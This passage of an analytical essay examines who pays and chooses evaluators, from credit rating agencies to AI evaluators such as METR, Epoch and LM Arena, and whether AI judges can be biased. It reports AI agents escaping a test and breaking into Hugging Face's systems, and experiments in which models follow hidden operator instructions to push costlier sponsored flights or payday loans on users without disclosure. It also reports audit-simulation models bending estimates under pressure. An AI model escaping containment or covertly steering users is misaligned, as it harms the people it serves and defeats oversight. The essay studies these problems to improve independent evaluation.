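The scheme works only if A expects B to be honest. Suppose the same manufacturer pays both laboratories, and A is sure that B will report a favourable result whatever it finds. With the payments in the table, A earns 166 for a favourable report and 138 for an unfavourable one, so reporting an unfavourable result honestly costs it 28. Making the payments nine times as large raises that cost to 252. If A thinks there is more than about a 20% chance that the manufacturer has captured B, the scheme rewards A for lying, even before A considers future orders from the manufacturer.

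To guard against collusion, Miller and colleagues suggest deciding which evaluators to compare only after all the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and sometimes bringing in an outside expert. Evaluators could also fund each other's payments, so that they can't all gain by colluding. But that doesn't cover money from outside the scheme, so a manufacturer can still make it worthwhile for every laboratory to lie. Peer prediction is therefore most promising when the evaluators don't depend on the same interested party.

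In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. They report that peer prediction restored most of the truthfulness one model had lost through malicious training.

### Making the evaluator bear the loss

If an evaluator has to compensate people who relied on a wrong report, she has a reason to be accurate no matter who chose her. Congress declared in the Dodd-Frank Act that credit rating agencies should face the same standards of liability as auditors, securities analysts and investment bankers. The Act also removed a rule that had protected the agencies from some lawsuits when issuers quoted their ratings in offering documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote the ratings. The refusal threatened to halt sales of new asset-backed securities, so the SEC allowed issuers to leave the ratings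 out. The International Institute of Law and Finance, a non-profit, has since petitioned the SEC to clarify that agencies are subject to this liability.

Fraud by a rating agency is also hard to prove, because a rating is an opinion surrounded by caveats. The US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013 over its ratings before the financial crisis, and Manns explains that the department had to show that the company knowingly committed fraud. S&P settled in 2015 as part of a deal worth about $1.4 billion. Manns would also let private parties sue agencies for gross negligence, with capped damages, which would cover some ratings that were careless but not fraudulent.

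Another proposal he cites, by Yair Listokin and Benjamin Taibleson, would pay agencies in the debt they rate. Suppose a bond pays 100 dollars or nothing, and an agency rates it as having a 1% chance of default when the true chance is 10%. The agency accepts 1,000 of these bonds as its fee, worth 99,000 dollars by its own rating. They are really worth 90,000, so the inflated rating costs the agency 9,000. The agency may still accept that loss to win the issuer's next deal. It would also own the bonds, which gives it a reason to delay downgrading them if the borrower gets into trouble.

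An insurer that bears the loss can also choose the evaluator. Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, started with money from fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty equipment burned down a building they covered. Some people have proposed a similar role for insurers in AI. But an insurer has less reason to care about harm that its policies exclude, or about losses larger than it could pay.

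## Who pays the evaluators of AI developers

Companies that build AI models do most of the published testing of those models. A developer usually releases a model with a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026), a preliminary mapping, traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The outside evaluators are few and tend to work for several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Outside evaluators' other funding comes largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

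The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss hidden payments. A count of evaluations also gives an afternoon's benchmark run as much weight as a month-long investigation. Anyone who reads a system card knows that the developer wrote it, so the 68% isn't a sign of concealment. Readers are more likely to misjudge the other 32%, because an outsider's report looks independent whatever the outsider gets in return.

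### Payment without a fee

METR, a nonprofit that assesses what AI models can do and what risks they pose, is funded by donations. It says it does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, and it cannot accept donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), METR announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

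Developers give METR, which evaluates AI models, access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for use. An evaluator can hardly work without these. It also benefits from early notice of a release, because results published on launch day get far more attention than results published a month later, and from permission to publish what it learned from confidential material. A developer can withdraw any of these favours without breaking a contract. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

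An evaluator that charges developers nothing can still lose money by upsetting one. Suppose a nonprofit receives $10 million a year in donations, $6 million of which donors give only because it can examine unreleased models. It thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping that access after a mild report and a 70% chance after a harsh one. Publishing the harsh report instead of the mild one would then reduce its expected donations by $1.2 million a year.

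Two nonprofits have described this pressure themselves. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and METR took no payment. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the two nonprofits had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Wanting other investigators to get in next time was public-spirited, but it still gave them a reason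 to be gentle, which readers can at least allow for because the nonprofits disclosed it.

The prospect of a job at an AI developer can also give evaluators a reason to favor developers. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff. An evaluator's employees may therefore expect to work for a developer one day. Donors can create the opposite incentive. Those who give because they fear AI may be more impressed by an alarming report than a reassuring one, and their expectations matter more when a few donors provide most of the money.

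Other evaluators take fees. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, to work inside Anthropic as an evaluator, and said it would fund Accenture's contribution directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments install AI systems, and customers who distrust AI will buy less of that help. This could give Accenture a second reason to stay on good terms with developers, much as consulting did for Arthur Andersen.

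### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of new and very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support in creating the benchmark, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

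Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, explained in January 2025 that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. He was responding to a complaint on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known about the funding. Epoch had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians that an AI company was funding the work, and it had not named the company. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had promised, but only orally, not to train models on them.

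Besiroglu called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch then published more of the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Epoch also said it would try to give future contributors clearer information about funding and access before they started work.

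The agreement between OpenAI and Epoch was a side contract. It denied mathematicians the chance to refuse to work for OpenAI, and when o3's score came out, it kept readers from asking who had seen the answers. But the agreement did not require any particular score, and no evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

In April 2025 Epoch ran the public version of o3 itself, and the model solved about 10% of the problems. This didn't settle the matter, because any of three differences could explain the gap between Epoch's result and OpenAI's without a false report. OpenAI may have given its model more computing time or better supporting software, the two tests used different selections of problems, and the public model was not identical to the one OpenAI had tested in December. The withheld solutions are a more useful safeguard. If a model did much worse on problems whose solutions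 its developer had never seen, readers would have reason to suspect the rest of its score.

### Private tests on LM Arena

LM Arena is a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that a few developers could test many unreleased versions of a model on the site and keep the scores of the rejected ones private. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models the site also ranks, so they had an interest of their own.

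Picking the highest of 27 ratings from one evaluator is a form of evaluator shopping. If all 27 versions had been equally good, and their ratings had varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points (an illustrative figure), the highest rating would have been about 20 points too high on average. But the versions differed, so part of the top version's lead would have been real.

LM Arena replied that its policy on private tests had been public, that every developer was free to submit more models, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody else could use. It also disputed some of the paper's figures. This fairly answers the charge of secret favours, but readers can't learn from a published policy how many versions a developer tested to get a particular score.

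New votes after a release can remove the part of the winning version's score that came from luck, but not the advantage of having picked the version voters like best, which may be the most charming rather than the most accurate. Earlier in the same month, Meta had advertised second place on the site for a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The public version ranked far lower when LM Arena tested it. LM Arena said that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as LM Arena expected developers to, and changed the policy. Neither episode shows that LM Arena falsified a score for a developer, since every vote may have been sincere and every rating correctly calculated.

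### The evaluators' own conditions

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published minimum conditions for independent evaluation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that they cover access to models, contingent pay and recusal. Access comes first because an evaluator who sees only what the developer selects can report honestly and still mislead. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe the recusal rule in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. It bars people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold its shares.

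Rules on score-dependent payment and share ownership would not have revealed who paid for FrontierMath, since OpenAI's money did not depend on a score and nobody at Epoch needed to own shares. A rule about shares also doesn't cover someone who hopes for a job at the company next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would therefore add compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, and standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, as American law does for financial auditors. An evaluator could then not charge a developer for fixing a fault the evaluator had found.

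A developer can avoid all these conditions by hiring an evaluator who doesn't insist on them. In September 2026 evaluators published a letter, which more than 200 researchers signed, also asking for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

METR's early agreements with developers required it to submit some reports for approval. In 2026, however, several developers gave METR internal information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* without receiving the right to approve the industry-wide report.

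In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals.

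Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, Anthropic said it reserved the right to approve reports while they built a working relationship. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. Reuters saw a contract, of a kind already in use, that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

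On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-level access to its models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team's six members have company laptops and office space, and METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in limited categories, such as customer data and certain details of a model's design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

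METR is the only evaluator with such terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system in which evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, while those at the middle level do not. An evaluator on a lower level can hope to move up. If Anthropic decides who has earned more freedom to publish, an evaluator that wants that freedom has a reason not to embarrass Anthropic in its first reports.

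Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a developer could still remove. The work had begun before the embedding agreement, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to disclose this, and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

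Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would give other companies a roadmap and so increase the risks that worry METR.

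His argument is plausible, but the redactions turned some of the hard information METR examined into soft information for everyone else. Readers have to trust METR's judgement that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago. It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would want that figure to be too high or too low. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a high figure might please investors but alarm regulators.

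Evaluators also need a developer's employees to talk to them. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denies. One of them says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. A contractual right to publish is less useful to an evaluator if nobody will tell it where to look.

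### Who chooses and who pays under the new rules

By early November 2026, several American laws and promises called for outside evaluation of AI developers. Some of the laws use the term "independent verification organisation" for an approved evaluator.

| Rule or promise | Status | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | In law since July 2026, with yearly audits from 2028 | The developer, which must hire a competent and financially independent auditor | In practice, the developer |
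| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | The state approves organisations, but no developer has to use one | Whoever orders an evaluation |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026, with registration by 2029 | The law only sets up a register of AI auditors | No new rule |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | The developer | Left open |
| Anthropic's embedding pledge | METR has access, and Accenture's partnership has been announced | Anthropic | Anthropic pays for Accenture, and METR uses its own money |
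| OpenAI's embedding pledge | Contracts not yet final in October 2026 | OpenAI | Not announced |

Only Illinois requires an audit. Its law requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). An auditor whom a developer hires and pays every year can't be fully independent of it financially. Financial independence here probably means having no shares in the developer or other business ties to it, which would still leave the auditor hoping to be hired again.

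The Californian laws let the state decide who counts as a qualified evaluator. That should keep out obvious frauds, but a developer that wants a lenient report can still choose the most lenient organisation on the list. An earlier version of SB 813 would also have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an approved organisation's standards. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes that version and says the bill failed this session, but the governor signed SB 813 in September. Connecticut's pilot, which the state enacted in May, offers something similar, since a developer that passes can use the result as evidence in a civil case. This makes a pass more valuable to the developer, so the choice of evaluator matters more.

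The FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses. Under this bill too, developers would hire the organisations themselves. The White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September, calls for companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify how the reviews should be done.

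None of these rules and promises takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. They concentrate on the evaluator's qualifications and access instead.

### Letting developers pay but not choose

Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make developers pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would then choose and pay the evaluators. The proposal resembles the Senate's abandoned plan for credit ratings but specifies much more of the procedure.

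Evaluators would bid for a job by submitting a plan that states what they will test, how, and what evidence they need. A committee would exclude unqualified bidders, then choose among the rest by rotation or competition. The developer could object to an evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not ask for a different evaluator merely because it expected a better result. The fund would pay when the evaluator reached agreed stages, such as handing over its evidence, and the administrator would never see the findings. If the developer withheld information, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer could not pass by withholding it.

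A protected part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the first evaluator could veto. These would work like the back-checks in Gujarat. Repeat tests suit some AI evaluations better than others. A second evaluator can rerun a mathematics benchmark on the same model in a few days, but it can't easily check a judgement that a developer's safeguards would stop a determined terrorist. The event that would prove that judgement wrong may never happen.

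Kalkar and colleagues would not pay evaluators more for finding more failures. Tirole's model supports such a bonus when others can verify the findings, but much of what an AI evaluator reports depends on interpretation. A bonus would be safer for failures that anyone can reproduce, such as a method that reliably makes a model ignore its safeguards.

Governments could also pay evaluators in place of developers, and Anthropic itself has said that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. But officials have interests too. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that the Trump administration told the government's testing centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the administration implemented a new executive order. A fund with its own income set by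 law would be harder to silence than an office inside a ministry, though legislators could still change its rules.

The people who make these proposals also have a stake in them. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or support such work, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists employees of METR, Apollo Research and an insurance business, the AI Underwriting Company, among its co-authors. A compulsory fund would create work for many of them. Readers can check their arguments, so this stake is no reason to reject them, but someone other than evaluators should decide how much evaluation developers must buy.

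### Making insurers pay for mistakes

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that the law make developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a model's danger would have to pay for the harm out of its own capital. A developer could still look for the most lenient insurer, but leniency would cost the insurer money, whereas an auditor keeps its fee whatever happens later.

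The insurer's incentive is limited to the losses it covers. In a hypothetical case, a policy pays up to $1 billion. Each year, the developer's model has a 10% chance of causing $500 million in ordinary harm and a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion disaster. A $10 million evaluation would halve one of these risks.

| Risk that the evaluation halves | Expected yearly saving to the insurer | Expected yearly saving to everyone |
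|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | $25 million | $25 million |
| Disaster | $5 million | $100 million |

The insurer would pay for the first evaluation but not the second, even though the second would do four times as much good. Insurance is therefore most promising for common and moderate harms, where insurers also have claims to learn from. The new laws in Illinois and the bills in Congress concentrate on catastrophes, where insurance is weakest. A law could raise the limit, but few insurers could survive a $20 billion claim.

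### Secrecy, scarce experts and speed

Developers have practical reasons for wanting to choose their evaluators. They have to show evaluators information that rivals or criminals would like to have, and they may trust an evaluator they know more than a stranger from a list. Reuters reports that negotiators discussed having the developer's employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and forbidding those evaluators to work at another developer at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets, but it would also make evaluators more dependent on the developer they work for. DeAngelo argued that an auditor with many clients can afford to lose one, and an evaluator limited to one developer at a time would lack that protection.

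Secrecy is a reason to limit who sees the evidence, but not to let the developer choose the evaluator or decide what to redact. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full report to the developer and an oversight body, publishing a shorter statement, and having an arbitrator settle disputes about access to information. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores using cryptography and special hardware to protect both sides' secrets. If such methods had been ready in 2024, Epoch might have been able to test o3 without OpenAI seeing the problems or Epoch seeing the model.

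A shortage of experts is harder to overcome. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and many of the people who can do this work have friends at the developers or used to work there. If a fund excluded everyone with such a tie, it might have nobody competent to assign. Testing can also be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes a tester who said his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws to test a model's hacking skills properly. He said each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that his team would be competing for them with the Russian and North Korean governments. A compulsory fund could pay for that more easily than a small nonprofit, and steady income would help it train new evaluators. For the first few years, though, it would probably have to accept evaluators with some ties to developers, disclose those ties,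 and spend more on repeat tests.

Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so the yearly audit in Illinois could be several models out of date before the next audit. Some evaluators think even a test just before release comes too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios that a model's public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. A company can use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it.

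The strongest argument for embedded evaluators is that they can watch a model during training. But people who share an office with a developer's staff every day may come to interpret ambiguous evidence the way the staff do. A fund could avoid a bidding process for each model by assigning an evaluator to a developer for, say, two years, and then replacing it with a different evaluator. The evaluator would be on site when needed, and the developer would have no say in whether it got another contract.

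## Whether an AI judge can have a stake in its verdict

Evaluators of AI models, both inside and outside the developer, now leave much of the marking to other AI models. An AI judge is a model that scores or compares the output of models or people. It can mark thousands of answers overnight for much less than human markers would charge. It may give the verdict an interested party wants, even though it has no bank account, clients or career and it isn't obvious that anyone could pay it. The right remedy depends on why it favors that party.

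Suppose the heater laboratory replaces its technician with an AI judge, which looks at photographs of tested heaters and decides whether a brown mark is scorching or harmless residue. The economic models of paid evaluators fit this judge only if four conditions hold. The judge must care about something besides accuracy, as the technician cares about her job. The manufacturer or another interested party must be able to give or withhold that thing. Buyers must find the verdict hard to check. And the prospect of gaining or losing that thing must affect the judge's verdicts.

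An AI judge's verdicts are usually hard to check, since people use it to avoid marking the answers themselves. Developers also have more power over a model than any client has over a laboratory, because they can rewrite its instructions, retrain it or delete it. It is much less clear whether a model cares about any of this, and whether caring would affect its verdicts.

An AI judge that cares about nothing can still be biased. If the laboratory's owner tells it to treat doubtful marks as residue, it may do so. Buyers are then as badly off as if someone had bribed the technician, but a regulator can't solve the problem by rewarding or penalizing the judge, because the conflict of interest is the owner's.

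### What could count as payment

The company that runs an AI judge may tell it which results to favour and hide this from readers. A developer with an interest in the results may have trained the judge on labels or rewards that reflect that interest. Or the model may have acquired a goal of its own that its verdicts can advance or hinder, such as avoiding retraining.

| What "payment" means | Who has the interest | How an outsider could find it |
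|---|---|---|
| An undisclosed instruction | The operator | Read the text that the operator gives the judge |
| Training on an interested party's labels or rewards | The developer | Compare the judge's verdicts with independent ones |
| A goal of the model's own | The model | Change what the model stands to gain or lose, and see whether its verdicts change |

Several experiments published in 2026 changed the text that a model reads to see how it responds to sponsors, pressure or high stakes. This method tests the effect of hidden instructions directly, but it tests a model's own goals only indirectly, because researchers can tell a model that something is at stake but can't be sure that it believes them or cares. The experiments don't test the effect of training, since the researchers used models that others had already trained. To test that, they could train two copies of one model, one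 on an interested company's labels and the other on independent labels, and have both grade the same answers.

### Hidden instructions

The clearest evidence comes from chatbots that recommend products. A company usually gives its chatbot standing instructions, called a system prompt, that the user doesn't see. If an airline pays a booking site to favour its flights, and the site writes this into the system prompt, the model carries out a side contract between the airline and the site without being a party to it.

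In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a model acts as the assistant on such a site. The user wants to fly to Mumbai, and the model can recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one for $500 to $700. Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 leading models would recommend the expensive flight. In the repeat, ten models that anyone can download recommended it in 46.9% of trials on average, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53%. Individual models ranged from 17% to 81%.

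In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. OpenAI's GPT-4o brought up a sponsored alternative in 79 of 100 trials, and in 71% of those it didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship. The researchers also told the models to promote payday lenders and had the user describe money troubles. Both OpenAI models mentioned payday loans in all 100 of their trials, and the ten other models did so in 958 of 1,000. These last figures come from a keyword search, so they may include a few warnings against the lenders.

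The size of the commission made almost no difference. Maier and colleagues varied the site's commission and the user's wealth in 1,200 trials with GPT-3.5, the other OpenAI model. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most five percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that share by about 80 points.

A larger bribe should tempt a human evaluator more, but GPT-3.5 had nothing to gain from the airline's commission, which went to the site. It followed the site's instruction to promote the airline's flight, though usually not when the user plainly couldn't afford it. An evaluator like this is easy to corrupt because the airline has to win over the site only once, and the same system prompt then affects every recommendation. A manufacturer would have to bribe each technician who might find a fault.

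An AI judge can be badly wrong without any reason to favour a result. Maier and colleagues used one to classify the replies, so the rates they measured depend on it. On the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o counted 47% as sponsored recommendations and a smaller OpenAI model counted 71%. In an early version of their program, the judge used its whole text allowance on reasoning and returned no verdict, which made the rate look like 4.7%.

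Maier and colleagues also tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a sentence to their request.

| What the user added | Sponsored recommendations, ten open models | Sponsored recommendations, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
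| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

They recommend asking for a table, but the table may not be the main reason for the improvement. The last request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule worked nearly as well by itself on the open models. Someone who relies on an AI judge can seldom give it such a simple rule, because she wouldn't need the judge if she could say exactly which answers were unsafe. She may also see only the final score and be unable to add anything to the prompt.

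### What readers notice

People rarely notice that a chatbot is working for a sponsor. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. They randomly labeled a fifth of the books as sponsored for the study, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the average share of correct answers when people named the books they thought the system had promoted, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

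| Form of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine lists sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot shows sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| As above, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Showing sponsored books first had little effect when the chatbot described them in much the same language as the others. The effect came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. The warning and labels reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by less than six percentage points, which could be due to chance. This agrees with the experiments in which people made too little allowance for a conflict of interest after learning about it.

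The chatbots seldom invented facts about the sponsored books, though they often exaggerated. They also described the other books flatly or added warnings about them, and these two habits predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise. Checking the claims about a sponsored book would therefore miss much of the bias. An AI judge that compares two answers could favour one in the same way, by looking harder for faults in the other.

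These shoppers may not have lost much, since the sponsored books were a random selection and people valued their choices about equally in every group. A shop's chatbot is also partly there to sell, and some customers may expect that. The experiments show that models will slant a comparison when the operator tells them to, but not how often the operators of AI judges give such instructions.

A model may also be told about its operator's interest and not act on it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with 40 artificial shopping cases. One model generated a single question for a simulated customer, and a second model, which was not told about the sponsor, used the answer to recommend one of two products. With neutral instructions, the sponsored product won in 40% of cases. Telling the first model that the platform would benefit from a sale of that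 product, while instructing it to remain helpful, changed none of the recommendations. Instructing it to focus the question on the sponsored product's best feature and leave out the rival product's best feature raised the share to 70%.

The cases were few and very similar, so a mild hint might work elsewhere. The prompts in the flight experiment appear to have asked for favouritism more openly, which may explain why they had an effect. But Li's result suggests that a model doesn't automatically adopt the interests of whoever runs it.

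Li's second model was honest, and checking only its reasoning would have revealed little wrong. An AI judge reviewed 20 of the slanted conversations and called every recommendation consistent with the customer's answer, although five were clearly worse for the customer. A separate score for how well the question covered the choice revealed the problem in all 20. Similarly, a manufacturer that chooses the test by writing the questions an AI judge answers about its heaters may get a favorable verdict without influencing the judge.

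### A job offer for the auditor

In his own experiment on delegated audit work, Wang put AI models under some of the pressures that human auditors face. Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm. The client had set aside much less money for unpaid bills, unsaleable stock or warranty claims than the audit team expected, which made the client look more profitable. In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the team expected $1.9 million to $2 million.

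The model first gave its own estimate. Then the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO) told it, without evidence, that the estimate was too high or too low. Wang ran the experiment on twelve settings, each combining a model with an amount of reasoning, and collected 9,050 second answers. For five of the settings, the table shows the average reduction in the estimate after someone called it too high, as a percentage of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's.

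| Model | Partner | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Google's Gemma 4, without reasoning | 52 | 45 | 0 |

The GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered their estimates for the CFO. Haiku did so in about a third of trials, and Qwen, which Wang tested in two settings, did so in about a quarter. Many models did change their estimates for other people, and Wang concludes that they distinguish between people who have a stake in the outcome and people who don't.

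The partner also has a stake, because the client pays fees. Sonnet never lowered its estimate when the CFO objected, but it did in 75% of trials when the partner made the same unsupported objection. A client could therefore try to get the estimate lowered by persuading the partner, as it could with a human junior. The models also had no evidence of who was objecting beyond the message itself, so an interested party might have even more influence by posing as an outside reviewer.

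The GPT-6 models and Opus rarely lowered an estimate, but they often raised one when the partner called it too low. This tendency is safe when the only interested party wants a flattering figure, but a rival or buyer who wanted a harsh one could exploit it.

The models changed their estimates when they received evidence, as they should have. When the client supplied a signed agreement and two other documents, Astra's first estimates were lower by 70% of the gap. But the client had chosen those documents. Even if a judge ignores pressure, a client can still influence it by choosing which true reports to show it, as long as the judge trusts documents.

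Wang also added career inducements to some of the messages. The partner mentioned that promotions were coming up and that the model was "the front runner". The CFO mentioned that the company would soon be hiring and had been impressed by the model's work. For comparison, other messages contained an irrelevant remark of similar length, for example that the partner had moved a team meeting to Thursday.

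The inducements made the models move their estimates less towards the figure that the partner or CFO wanted. Averaged over all settings, the models closed 5.8 percentage points less of the gap to that figure than they did with the irrelevant remark. They were also 41 percentage points more likely to refer the matter to someone more senior.

The inducements may have reduced movement partly through praise, because both complimented the model. An early version of the partner's irrelevant remark, which said that the working papers were in good order, reduced movement by itself. Compared with that version, the inducement reduced movement significantly in only four settings. The increase in referrals is better evidence that the models recognised an improper offer, since the irrelevant remarks produced no similar increase.

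### Incentives that leave no message

A model that turns down a textbook bribe may only have learned to recognize the textbook example. Accountancy's code of ethics has a section on employment with an audit client, and the models were probably trained on it and many exam questions about it. Opus labeled the CFO's hint a threat to independence in every trial. It also mentioned the promotion hint every time, but never labeled it a threat. The code doesn't list promotion within the firm as a threat to independence, yet a partner who controls promotions can influence an auditor at least as much as a client with a job to offer.

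Wang also assumes that a model has nothing to gain or lose. The model wasn't going to become a manager or a controller, so the offer was made only to the character it was playing. We learn little about whether an actor would take a bribe by watching him refuse one on stage. The experiment is useful to an audit firm because it shows what a deployed model might do when a real client hints at a similar offer. It is much weaker evidence of whether a model's own interests could distort its verdicts.

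An incentive that a developer builds in through training would be harder for the model to recognise, because it would not appear in any message. Suppose a company sells a chatbot and also trains a judge to identify unsafe answers. Independent experts would call 400 of 1,000 borderline answers unsafe. The company's labellers follow a guideline that its sales staff helped write, and call only 300 unsafe. A judge that learns perfectly from those labels will also call 300 unsafe. When the company tests the judge on new answers labelled by the same people, it will find no errors.

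This judge could report every bribe and still let through 100 answers that independent experts would have stopped. It resembles the heater laboratory that sincerely believes in a lenient test method. The company could get a similar result with honest labels by training several judges and keeping the one that passed the most answers from its chatbot, a form of evaluator shopping. Independent experts could expose the bias by re-marking a random sample of the answers.

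In this example, the company has a stake in the verdict, but the judge doesn't, because it doesn't want anything. Training passes the company's preference on to the judge. Wang's results neither support nor rule out this kind of bias, because he compared each model with itself under different messages. Any leniency present under every message would have cancelled out.

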